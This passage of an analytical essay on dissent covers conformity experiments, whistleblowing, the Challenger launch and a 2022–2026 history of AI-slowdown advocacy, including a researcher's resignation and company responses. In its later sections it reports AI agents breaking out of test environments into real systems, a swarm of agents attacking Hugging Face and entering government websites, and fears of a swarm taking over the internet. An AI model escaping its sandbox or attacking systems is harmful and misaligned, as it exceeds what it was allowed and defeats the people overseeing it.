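The people on this list are known partly because they did well. The list would not include an employee who raised a concern, got a poor appraisal and left for an ordinary software job. It also does not show what the people on it would have earned by staying while OpenAI's shares were rising steeply.

Demand for researchers protected dissenters. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced that it had parted ways with Barret Zoph, one of its leaders. OpenAI announced that it was hiring him and two colleagues and had planned to for weeks (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup*, 2026). Kahn and Goldman treated the episode as a sign of a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent" in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira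 Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026). Zoph was not a dissenter, but a company short of people with his skills has a strong reason to overlook a public break with a previous employer.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had some of the same protection. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni had helped found Apollo. Other safety organisations would probably see their dismissal as a sign of commitment. A rival developer would gain a skilled researcher but might be less sure, because it also has secrets and outside evaluators, and it can't check OpenAI's charge any better than the public can.

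A policy adviser, a recruiter or a contractor who labels training data is easier to replace, and few companies would compete to hire one who had left while facing an accusation. Immigration status adds to the risk. A worker on an H-1B visa, which ties permission to stay in the United States to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A three-month job search could force that worker to move their family abroad, while a citizen with savings could live on them and keep looking.

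People who do the same job also differ in how much money they can afford to lose. Kokotajlo put 85% of his family's wealth at risk. For a colleague with $20 million, the same sum would have been less than a tenth. Early employees of successful AI companies can often afford to give up a large amount, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Recent recruits have less saved and more equity still to vest, but they may be closer to the day-to-day work and see problems sooner. Public dissent will therefore come disproportionately from people who are senior, rich or already leaving.

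Even they lose some things that are hard to replace. Balesni could discuss limits on unmonitorable models with OpenAI's directors because he worked there. Korbak could see the records of the Hugging Face attack, which a new employer can't show him even if it pays him more. OpenAI still publishes work on safety cases, the programme Wang helped to lead, but she can no longer say from the inside whether the company is doing it properly.

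## How a lone dissenter changes a decision

In experiments, a lone dissenter seldom persuades the others immediately. More often, she makes it easier for other people to disagree or gets the group to examine more of the evidence, and she can do both even when she is wrong.

### Breaking a unanimous majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group secretly worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that people are normally wrong less than 1% of the time on this task, but the 123 men who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the men never did.

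Asch then changed the number of opponents and gave some of the men company:

| Who else was answering | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| One opponent | Very few |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| A majority, and one person who answered correctly | A quarter as many as against a unanimous majority |
| A majority, and one person who was even more wrong than the majority | 9% |

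The dissenter in the last row gave no useful information about the lines, but he showed that a person could disagree with the group. That is enough for people with a threshold of one in Granovetter's model, who act once one other person has. The men felt warmly towards a partner who answered correctly, but denied that he had made them more independent. A dissenter may therefore get little credit from the people she helps.

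People conform more after an ally joins the majority than after an ally leaves. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the men went on to make errors about as often as men who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

A dissenter can also make people more independent later, on a different question. In *Modelling courage* (Nemeth and Chiles, 1988), groups of four judged the colour of blue slides, and in some groups one person called them green. The participants then faced a majority that called red slides orange. Those who had seen someone dissent conformed much less than those who had not, and those who had seen the dissenter stick to "green" throughout were almost completely independent.

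Asch's main result has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Rod Bond and Peter Smith found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. Franzen and Mader's own experiment, with 202 people in Bern, found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. When the rest of the group said yes, 72% of participants did too, compared with 29% when the group said no. The average gap across five such questions was 38 percentage points.

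### Persuading the others

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's design. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, in which two members secretly worked for the researchers. When the pair called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. When the pair called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the other four said "green" in only 1.25%.

The consistent pair changed about 12 of the other four members' 144 answers, a much smaller share than a majority of three changed in Asch's experiment. But on a later test, most of the people who had heard the consistent pair had shifted their boundary between blue and green.

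Other experiments found the same gap between public and private influence. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) describes a 1974 study in which groups discussed compensation for an injured person and one member argued for a much lower sum. Nobody lowered their figure during the discussion, but the dissenter substantially influenced their private judgments and their judgments of similar cases. Wendy Wood and colleagues reviewed 97 experiments in 1994 and also found that minorities had most influence in private and on related questions. A dissenter who sees no one change their mind in a meeting may therefore underestimate her effect. But private influence does little good if the group makes an irreversible decision in that meeting.

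A dissenter can be consistent without always giving the same answer. In a later version of the slide experiment, the minority varied its answers with the brightness of the slides and won over the majority on about a fifth of trials, according to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*. Someone who objects to one launch and accepts another can still seem consistent if she explains how they differ.

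### New information and wider thinking

A dissenter may know something the others don't. A group can also fail to use what its members already know between them. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Brown and Green. All three know the same four good points about Brown. Green has six good points, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each therefore prefers Brown by four points to two, although together they know enough to prefer Green by six to four.

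In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the information that shows which option is best is scattered among a group's members, so no one can identify that option alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that 83% of groups chose the best candidate when everyone had all the information, but only 18% did when it was scattered. Disagreement didn't help, though they had expected it to. Among groups with scattered information, those whose members started with different preferences chose the best candidate 12% of the time, against 24% for those that started in agreement.

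*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a better-controlled test, in which 135 groups of three chose among four candidates. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began by disagreeing found it significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. This was mainly because they discussed the case more intensively, and partly because their discussions were less biased towards what they already believed. Groups did better still when one member favoured the right candidate from the start.

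Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued that a dissenting minority makes people think more widely, whereas a majority makes them concentrate on its own view. In one of her experiments, people looked for words in strings of letters such as "tNOWap". They first saw NOW, then learned that others had first seen WON, reading backwards. If they believed that most of the group had seen WON first, they started reading backwards too and used other methods less. If they believed that only a minority had, they read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

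In the 1990 study, 66 students listened to lists of words and wrote down the first category they noticed, which was fruit. Some then heard, after each of three lists, that one other person in their group of four had first noticed birds. These students later recalled 60% of the words, compared with 48% for students who heard nothing about the others. Students who heard three times that everyone else had noticed birds recalled only 39%. Hearing once that others had noticed birds had no reliable effect. The result suggests that people pay closer attention after hearing a minority disagree repeatedly, though the study measured recall of words rather than the quality of decisions.

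### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Managers who want these benefits sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a plan whether or not she believes the arguments. This seems to remove the career risk of dissent, since nobody can blame her for doing what her manager asked.

Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, but participants who thought they had heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original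 view.

People might have reacted this way because they didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One privately agreed with the assigned position, another privately disagreed, and the third's opinion was unknown. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than the other groups. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A role-player also can't show them that someone looked at the same facts and came to a different conclusion.

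A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissenter at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Charles Schwenk in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Nemeth's experiments compare devil's advocates with real dissenters, but a manager may not have a real dissenter. If someone in the company does disagree, asking her to speak will probably achieve more than asking a colleague to play devil's advocate.

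### Why a costly warning can be more believable

A warning may be hard to believe when the person giving it risks nothing, because people can then give it for many reasons. Suppose a tester reviews 100 launches. She is convinced that 10 of them are dangerous, and is right about 5. In another 30 she sees no particular danger but would like a delay because her own work is late, and 5% of those launches are dangerous. If she risks nothing by warning, she warns about all 40, and only 16% of those launches are dangerous. A manager who delays a launch only when the chance of danger is above 30% will ignore every warning.

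Now suppose each warning costs her $20,000 in lost standing. Stopping a launch she believes is dangerous is worth $50,000 to her, and a convenient delay is worth $5,000, so she now warns only about the 10 launches that really worry her. Half of these warnings are correct, so the manager listens. Economists call this costly signalling, an idea Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful.

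The cost is useful only between $5,000 and $50,000. Below that range it doesn't discourage insincere warnings, and above it the tester says nothing, so the company hears about none of the 5 dangers. It also deters people unequally. A junior tester with debts may keep quiet about a danger she is sure of, while a rich colleague can afford to complain on a whim. Paying the cost shows only that the tester believes what she says. If her convictions were right 5% of the time, paying $20,000 would show that she was sincere, but her warnings would still usually be wrong.

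The company can get the same benefit at a lower cost to honest people. If the tester lost $20,000 only when a warning proved false, she would expect to lose $10,000 on a warning she believed and $19,000 on one she didn't, so she would still give only the sincere warnings. She could also spend a weekend reproducing the fault. Few people would do that just to get a convenient delay, and it would give the manager something to check. An employee who resigns and gives up equity, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, also sends a costly signal, but can't give another warning from inside.

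There is some experimental evidence that people find dissenters more persuasive when they suffer for their views. In *No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006), participants read a jury discussion in which four jurors wanted to convict and two wanted to acquit. Participants found the two more persuasive when the other jurors harassed them. In some cases this happened only when the two made weak arguments, perhaps because participants took their courage as evidence. Participants may also have sided with them out of sympathy. Either way, people could find a bad argument more convincing than they should because someone suffered for making it.

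### From student groups to organisations

Most of these experiments used students who didn't know each other, had no boss and would never work together again. A real career cost would presumably make people conform more. Franzen and Mader suggest that dissent might be more acceptable among friends than among strangers, which would make people conform less.

Higher stakes can make people conform more when a question is hard. In a 1996 study, Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify suspects and paid some of them for accuracy. Payment roughly halved conformity on easy questions, to 15%, but increased it on hard ones, probably because people who were unsure and wanted to be right relied more on the others' answers. Whether an AI model is safe to release is a hard question, so telling a team how much depends on the answer may make its members copy each other more.

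Conformity also appears in ordinary discussion. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) describes a study in which 58 people gave their opinions on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it in groups for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and recorded what information they asked for before deciding. Groups tended to ask for information that supported the choice they already favoured. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, much as in Nemeth's work with students. But these groups were still temporary, and no member could fire another.

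The evidence from real teams is less favourable to dissent. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams and found that those with more disagreement about their tasks performed worse on average. This may be because struggling teams argue more, but members of a permanent team can also take an objection personally and remember it for months, which an hour-long laboratory experiment can't reproduce.

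### Whistleblowers and penalties for fraud

Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare official decisions made with and without a whistleblower. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, did this for US cases against companies that had misreported their finances. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives their estimates:

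| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Call and colleagues advised caution about the exact effect sizes, because the data are skewed. In 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases, the employee came forward after the authorities had begun to investigate, so these employees did not alert anyone to the fraud. They may have helped by pointing out which documents mattered, since regulators can demand a company's documents but may not know which ones to look for.

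Whistleblowers might also be more common in the worst cases, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. In *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, an earlier version that covered more years, Call, Martin and colleagues (2015) adjusted for how long the violation lasted, how the share price reacted and how many top executives the authorities named. Penalties were still higher with a whistleblower, though regulators may know of aggravating facts that these measures miss.

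Most of the whistleblowers in the 2018 study had complained to a federal agency that their employer had punished them for reporting misconduct. Regulators may have believed them more because they had been punished, or said they had. The study can't separate that effect from the value of their information, and its data don't show whether regulators used the complaints at all.

It also leaves out warnings that led to no case. Harry Markopolos first told the US financial regulator about Bernie Madoff's investment fraud in 2000. He reported his concerns five times, and by his account nobody listened until it was far too late.

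### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before that the O-rings might not seal in cold weather.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument over whether to launch from testimony. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by this but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point the engineers had won the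 argument.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight. Boisjoly remembered the other engineers saying nothing. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

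The dissenters here had allies and some evidence, and their managers had listened to them for hours. Lund's change of side resembles the desertion in Asch's experiment, but the engineers Thompson and Boisjoly did not give in to the majority. They lost because they had no vote, and four managers could reverse the recommendation without them.

The evidence also had a weakness. NASA staff pointed out that soot had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when they asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. He told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove it was safe. Lund agreed that the roles had switched. Who has to prove their case decides the outcome when nobody knows enough to prove either one. If a launch has a 10% chance of killing the crew, nobody can prove that it will fail or that it is safe.

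Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the commission that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules and that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. A limit of 53°F might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not mention it when he spoke to the programme manager later that night.

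The officials with final authority therefore never learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard the next morning that there had been a concern and that everyone had agreed to go ahead. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that the engineers almost unanimously opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

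Five engineers had led the call for delay, and Axios' *Unheard whistles* (2026) reports that they suffered greatly for it. One of them, Bob Ebeling, named the group the Five Lepers. Until shortly before his death in 2016, he blamed himself for failing to convince Thiokol and NASA.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, after several years of seeing it on flights that came back safely. She did not think poor communication was the main cause of the decision to launch. On her account, the managers followed their usual rules, and the engineers' evidence looked weak under those rules. Senior officials who applied the same rules might have approved the launch even if someone had told them about the objections.

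## How slowing AI development went from a fringe proposal to company policy

People who wanted to slow AI development had much longer to make their case than the engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch, who had one evening. They argued for nearly four years before leading companies began to slow it, in a limited way, in autumn 2026. One researcher's resignation got most of the attention that autumn, but it is hard to tell how much of what followed would have happened without him.

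### An idea that safety researchers avoided

Katja Grace, the critic of "weirdness points", took up the idea in December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She argued that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down, and preferred to try to design a safe superhuman system before anyone built a dangerous one. She thought they applied a double standard, because they were enthusiastic about tackling a huge technical problem but treated a huge coordination problem as a reason to give up.

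Grace defined slowing broadly, to include reducing funding for AI in general, moving researchers from riskier to safer work, and halting one kind of work until its developers were confident it was safe. She had no strong view on whether any of these would help. She complained that people said "of course not" to slowing AI and then stopped thinking about it.

Some of their reasons were serious arguments, which the blogger Scott Alexander had set out shortly before. A slowdown led by American safety advocates might mostly hold back the most careful companies, so that reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. Coordinating with every country seemed nearly impossible. Asking for a slowdown would also antagonise AI developers, many of whom were friends of the safety researchers and whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously inside the companies. Losing that goodwill would also hurt the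 career prospects of anyone who hoped to work at one of those companies.

Grace suspected that people also had less respectable motives. People dislike obstructing someone else's project, and some were embarrassed to be on the same side as Luddites. The phrase "slow down AI" made them think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could equally mean lobbying companies to agree on when to delay a release. She agreed with another writer that the subject had been under a "quasi-taboo". She was relying on her own conversations, and warned that people in other parts of the field might have had different conversations.

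She also disputed the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists paused certain experiments in the 1970s until they agreed on rules. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning. These examples show that societies often accept long delays for safety or ethical reasons. They are a weaker answer to Alexander's first argument, because a country that forgoes vaccines or cloning doesn't fear that a rival will use them against it.

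### The 2023 letter and the campaigners

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed it to ask all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped, and Musk had announced his own AI company by July.

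Sam Altman said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper on language models the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm AI was already causing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thought in 2026 that slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous models. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

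If he is right, there was some reason to neglect an immediate pause, but not to neglect the preparations. Amodei's plan now depends on common limits for companies, help from governments and an understanding with China, which may all take years to arrange. Three more years of work on these might have been valuable even if a six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved nothing. Grace had suggested this kind of work, such as getting companies to agree in advance on the precautions they would take in specific situations.

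Campaign groups kept up the demand. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023, and members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, blocked the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices until police arrested several of them. Besides the low pay and hostility that MacAskill mentioned, campaigners can suffer for one another's conduct, as PauseAI did after the alleged threat by a Stop AI activist. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many people agreed with the campaigners but stayed away to protect their careers.

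### Seven posts by Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He explained why in the rest of his seven posts. He expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. He described Anthropic's staff as understanding the stakes but trapped in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's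 blog post (paddo, 2026). He thought no private company should make this decision alone, and that a remedy might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he gave up the protection that a rival's job offer had given earlier dissenters. He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested.

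The first post had over 100 million views by the next morning. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) gives its total a week later as 169 million views and 164,000 reposts. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and a similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Far fewer people read Coxon's reasons. His post about executives' private fears had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, less than a quarter of what the first post had by then.

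### Colleagues who agreed

By the next morning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution, and two safety researchers, speaking for themselves, said the companies should slow down.

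paddo credits these replies for the huge audience, since earlier resignations with the same message had met silence from inside the company. That is plausible, because Hubinger answered while the post was still spreading. But both earlier resignations came before July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The public may simply have been readier to listen. The Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post. Three resignations are too few to separate these causes.

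Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, like the one Kuran described in the Eastern Europe of 1989. The comparison fits what Coxon wrote about private fear, but it fits less well with how much people at these companies had already said in public. Hundreds of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Hubinger's chief executive had been warning about AI for years. Hubinger added a number and an admission that there was no plan. That probably took some courage, but less than it would have at a company whose leaders denied the danger.

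Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published the same day, he said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and needed to slow down. Coxon, however, was open to a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Paddo saw Amodei's agreement as a way of keeping control, because Anthropic would still choose its own speed. This fairly describes the first step in Amodei's plan, in which the company lets outside evaluators watch, but it leaves out the second and third, in which governments would help set limits for every company.

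### What the critics said

Many critics questioned whether Coxon was qualified. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Others called Coxon a junior employee or a Democratic operative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended him, although he thinks the extinction timeline is absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called some of these attacks lies and pointed out that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

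Marcus also noted that Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues believed, but not to whether they were right. Coxon had spent three years inside the company, and several colleagues confirmed his account of their beliefs. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim preposterous and suggested that working in these companies distorts people's judgement. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

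In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that the researcher had not said what anyone should do about the danger. The researcher had said a temporary ban might be needed, but did not explain who would impose it or how anyone would check that China complied. Advocates of a slowdown have had to answer those questions since Alexander raised them in 2022.

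### What companies and governments did next

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after the resignation. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar promise.

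| 2026 | Step | Direct effect on the speed of AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for outside evaluators | None |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days at one company |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers wait, though research can continue |
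| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks for one model |

The dates of OpenAI's pause come from the company's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Lau and colleagues date the pause to 25 September, probably because the public learned of it that day.

The accord was a surprise because Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures provide checks on what companies do but don't limit how fast they may develop AI.

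No binding rules followed. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called Coxon's posts "scary as hell" and was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By 29 September their talks were at a standstill, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but he had been drafting it since before Coxon resigned.

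Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves, and announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until January to work on security and alignment, though smaller experiments would continue. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

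Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate was that a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about a sixteenth of the delay. One would expect a small effect when the company's other research continues and its rivals don't have to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected more broadly that Anthropic's attempt to set an example on safety by staying near the front encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

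Whether slowing AI has become company policy therefore depends on the definition. Both companies' delays count under Grace's broad definition, but neither is the six-month halt by every developer that the 2023 signatories wanted, or the ban that Coxon suggested. Amodei still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the delay.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

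Coxon resigned on a Tuesday and Amodei's essay came out that Saturday, but Coxon was not responsible for everything that followed. Some of the autumn's events were certainly under way before he wrote anything. On 9 September California's governor signed two bills on AI evaluators and auditors, which the legislature had already passed.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, and the resignation was not one of them. He wrote that since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. People don't always know or admit why they changed their minds, and a chief executive has reason not to credit an employee who has just accused him of recklessness. Still, both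 reasons refer to real events that happened before the resignation.

The incidents best explain OpenAI's pause. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and around the same time the company disclosed that its agents had entered US and Australian government websites. Companies had already responded to such incidents by pausing work before Coxon resigned. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations in the summer after their models broke out, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

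Dissent inside OpenAI had apparently achieved less. The New York Times reported on 29 September that, to keep releases on schedule, executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. If that is accurate, the company acted only after the incidents had confirmed the warnings. The employees may still have helped, since a company can respond faster to a problem its staff have already explained.

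Amodei's own views had also been moving this way. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he warned of "real danger" to civilisation. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI, and in July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, from which he took the name of his September essay. He could hardly have worked out a three-step plan and an offer to outside evaluators from scratch in four days, though the uproar may have led him to finish a half-written essay sooner.

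Commercial motives are harder to assess because the companies had financial reasons both to slow down and to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and a serious accident or a reputation for recklessness could have hurt the share sales. Slowing down also does a company less harm if its rivals do the same. In September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. But investors also pay for growth, and delaying a model gives competitors a chance to catch up. Commercial motives probably explain the form of the response better than the decision to respond, since most of the promises were voluntary and inexpensive, or depended on other companies doing the same.

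The differences between the companies' responses are weak evidence of Coxon's influence. He accused only OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two made the firmest promises, while Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI just endorsed the essay, as one would expect if public anger had driven the response. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins in July and officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the pattern would probably have been much the same without him.

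### What would have happened without each of them

The question about Coxon can be put as a sum. Suppose that on 7 September Amodei had a 60% chance of publishing such an essay that month, and that the resignation raised it to 80%. If the resignation could only have encouraged him, the chance that he published because of it is

(80% − 60%) / 80% = 25%.

If the chance beforehand were 10%, the answer would be 88%. Nobody knows the true figures, but his earlier essays, the July statement and the Hugging Face attack suggest the essay was fairly likely anyway.

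Coxon deserves less credit for the later events. If there was a 25% chance that the essay depended on his resignation, and a 40% chance that the accord depended on the essay, then there was only a 10% chance that the accord depended on his resignation through the essay. He may also have contributed in other ways, such as through public pressure on the White House. OpenAI's pause would probably have happened without him or the essay.

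His effect on public attention is much more certain. Without him, far fewer people that September would have heard that some AI developers fear their own work, and Hubinger would have had no reason to publish his 10% figure that day. It is less clear whether the attention lasted or changed any decision. Congress had passed no law by the end of the month, and neither company adopted the ban he suggested.

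Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood his employer. But at least two other Anthropic researchers backed the same account, so it would probably have held up even if Hubinger had said nothing. If none of them had spoken, Coxon's claim about private fear would have rested on his word alone.

People who attracted less notice may have mattered as much. Korbak and Balesni worked on METR's investigation of the attack before OpenAI dismissed them, and Amodei linked to that investigation when he described how the swarm had behaved. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so companies would have known of it without Korbak and Balesni, but they would have known less about how the agents cooperated, which was the part that alarmed Amodei.

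Grace's influence is the hardest to judge. She noticed that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them, and the 2023 letter came only three months after her essay. But Alexander and others were already debating the idea, and GPT-4 would probably have provoked a call for a pause even if she had not written her essay. At most, she seems to have brought the discussion among safety researchers forward by some months. The letter delayed no model, but it made the idea well known enough that Amodei felt he had to explain in 2026 why he had rejected it.

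Amodei made the largest difference that can be traced to one person. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators within hours, and Anthropic could not have delayed its next model if Amodei, its chief executive, had opposed the delay. He had the authority that Coxon and the Challenger engineers lacked. However, another chief executive with the same evidence and equally worried staff might have made the same choice.

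Dated drafts of the September essay would help to show how much difference Coxon made. If an August draft already contained the promise on evaluators, he affected the timing at most. The subscribers' lawsuit might make such documents public, because the court would want to know when each company decided to slow down in order to judge whether they coordinated.

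## How one person can weigh the risk

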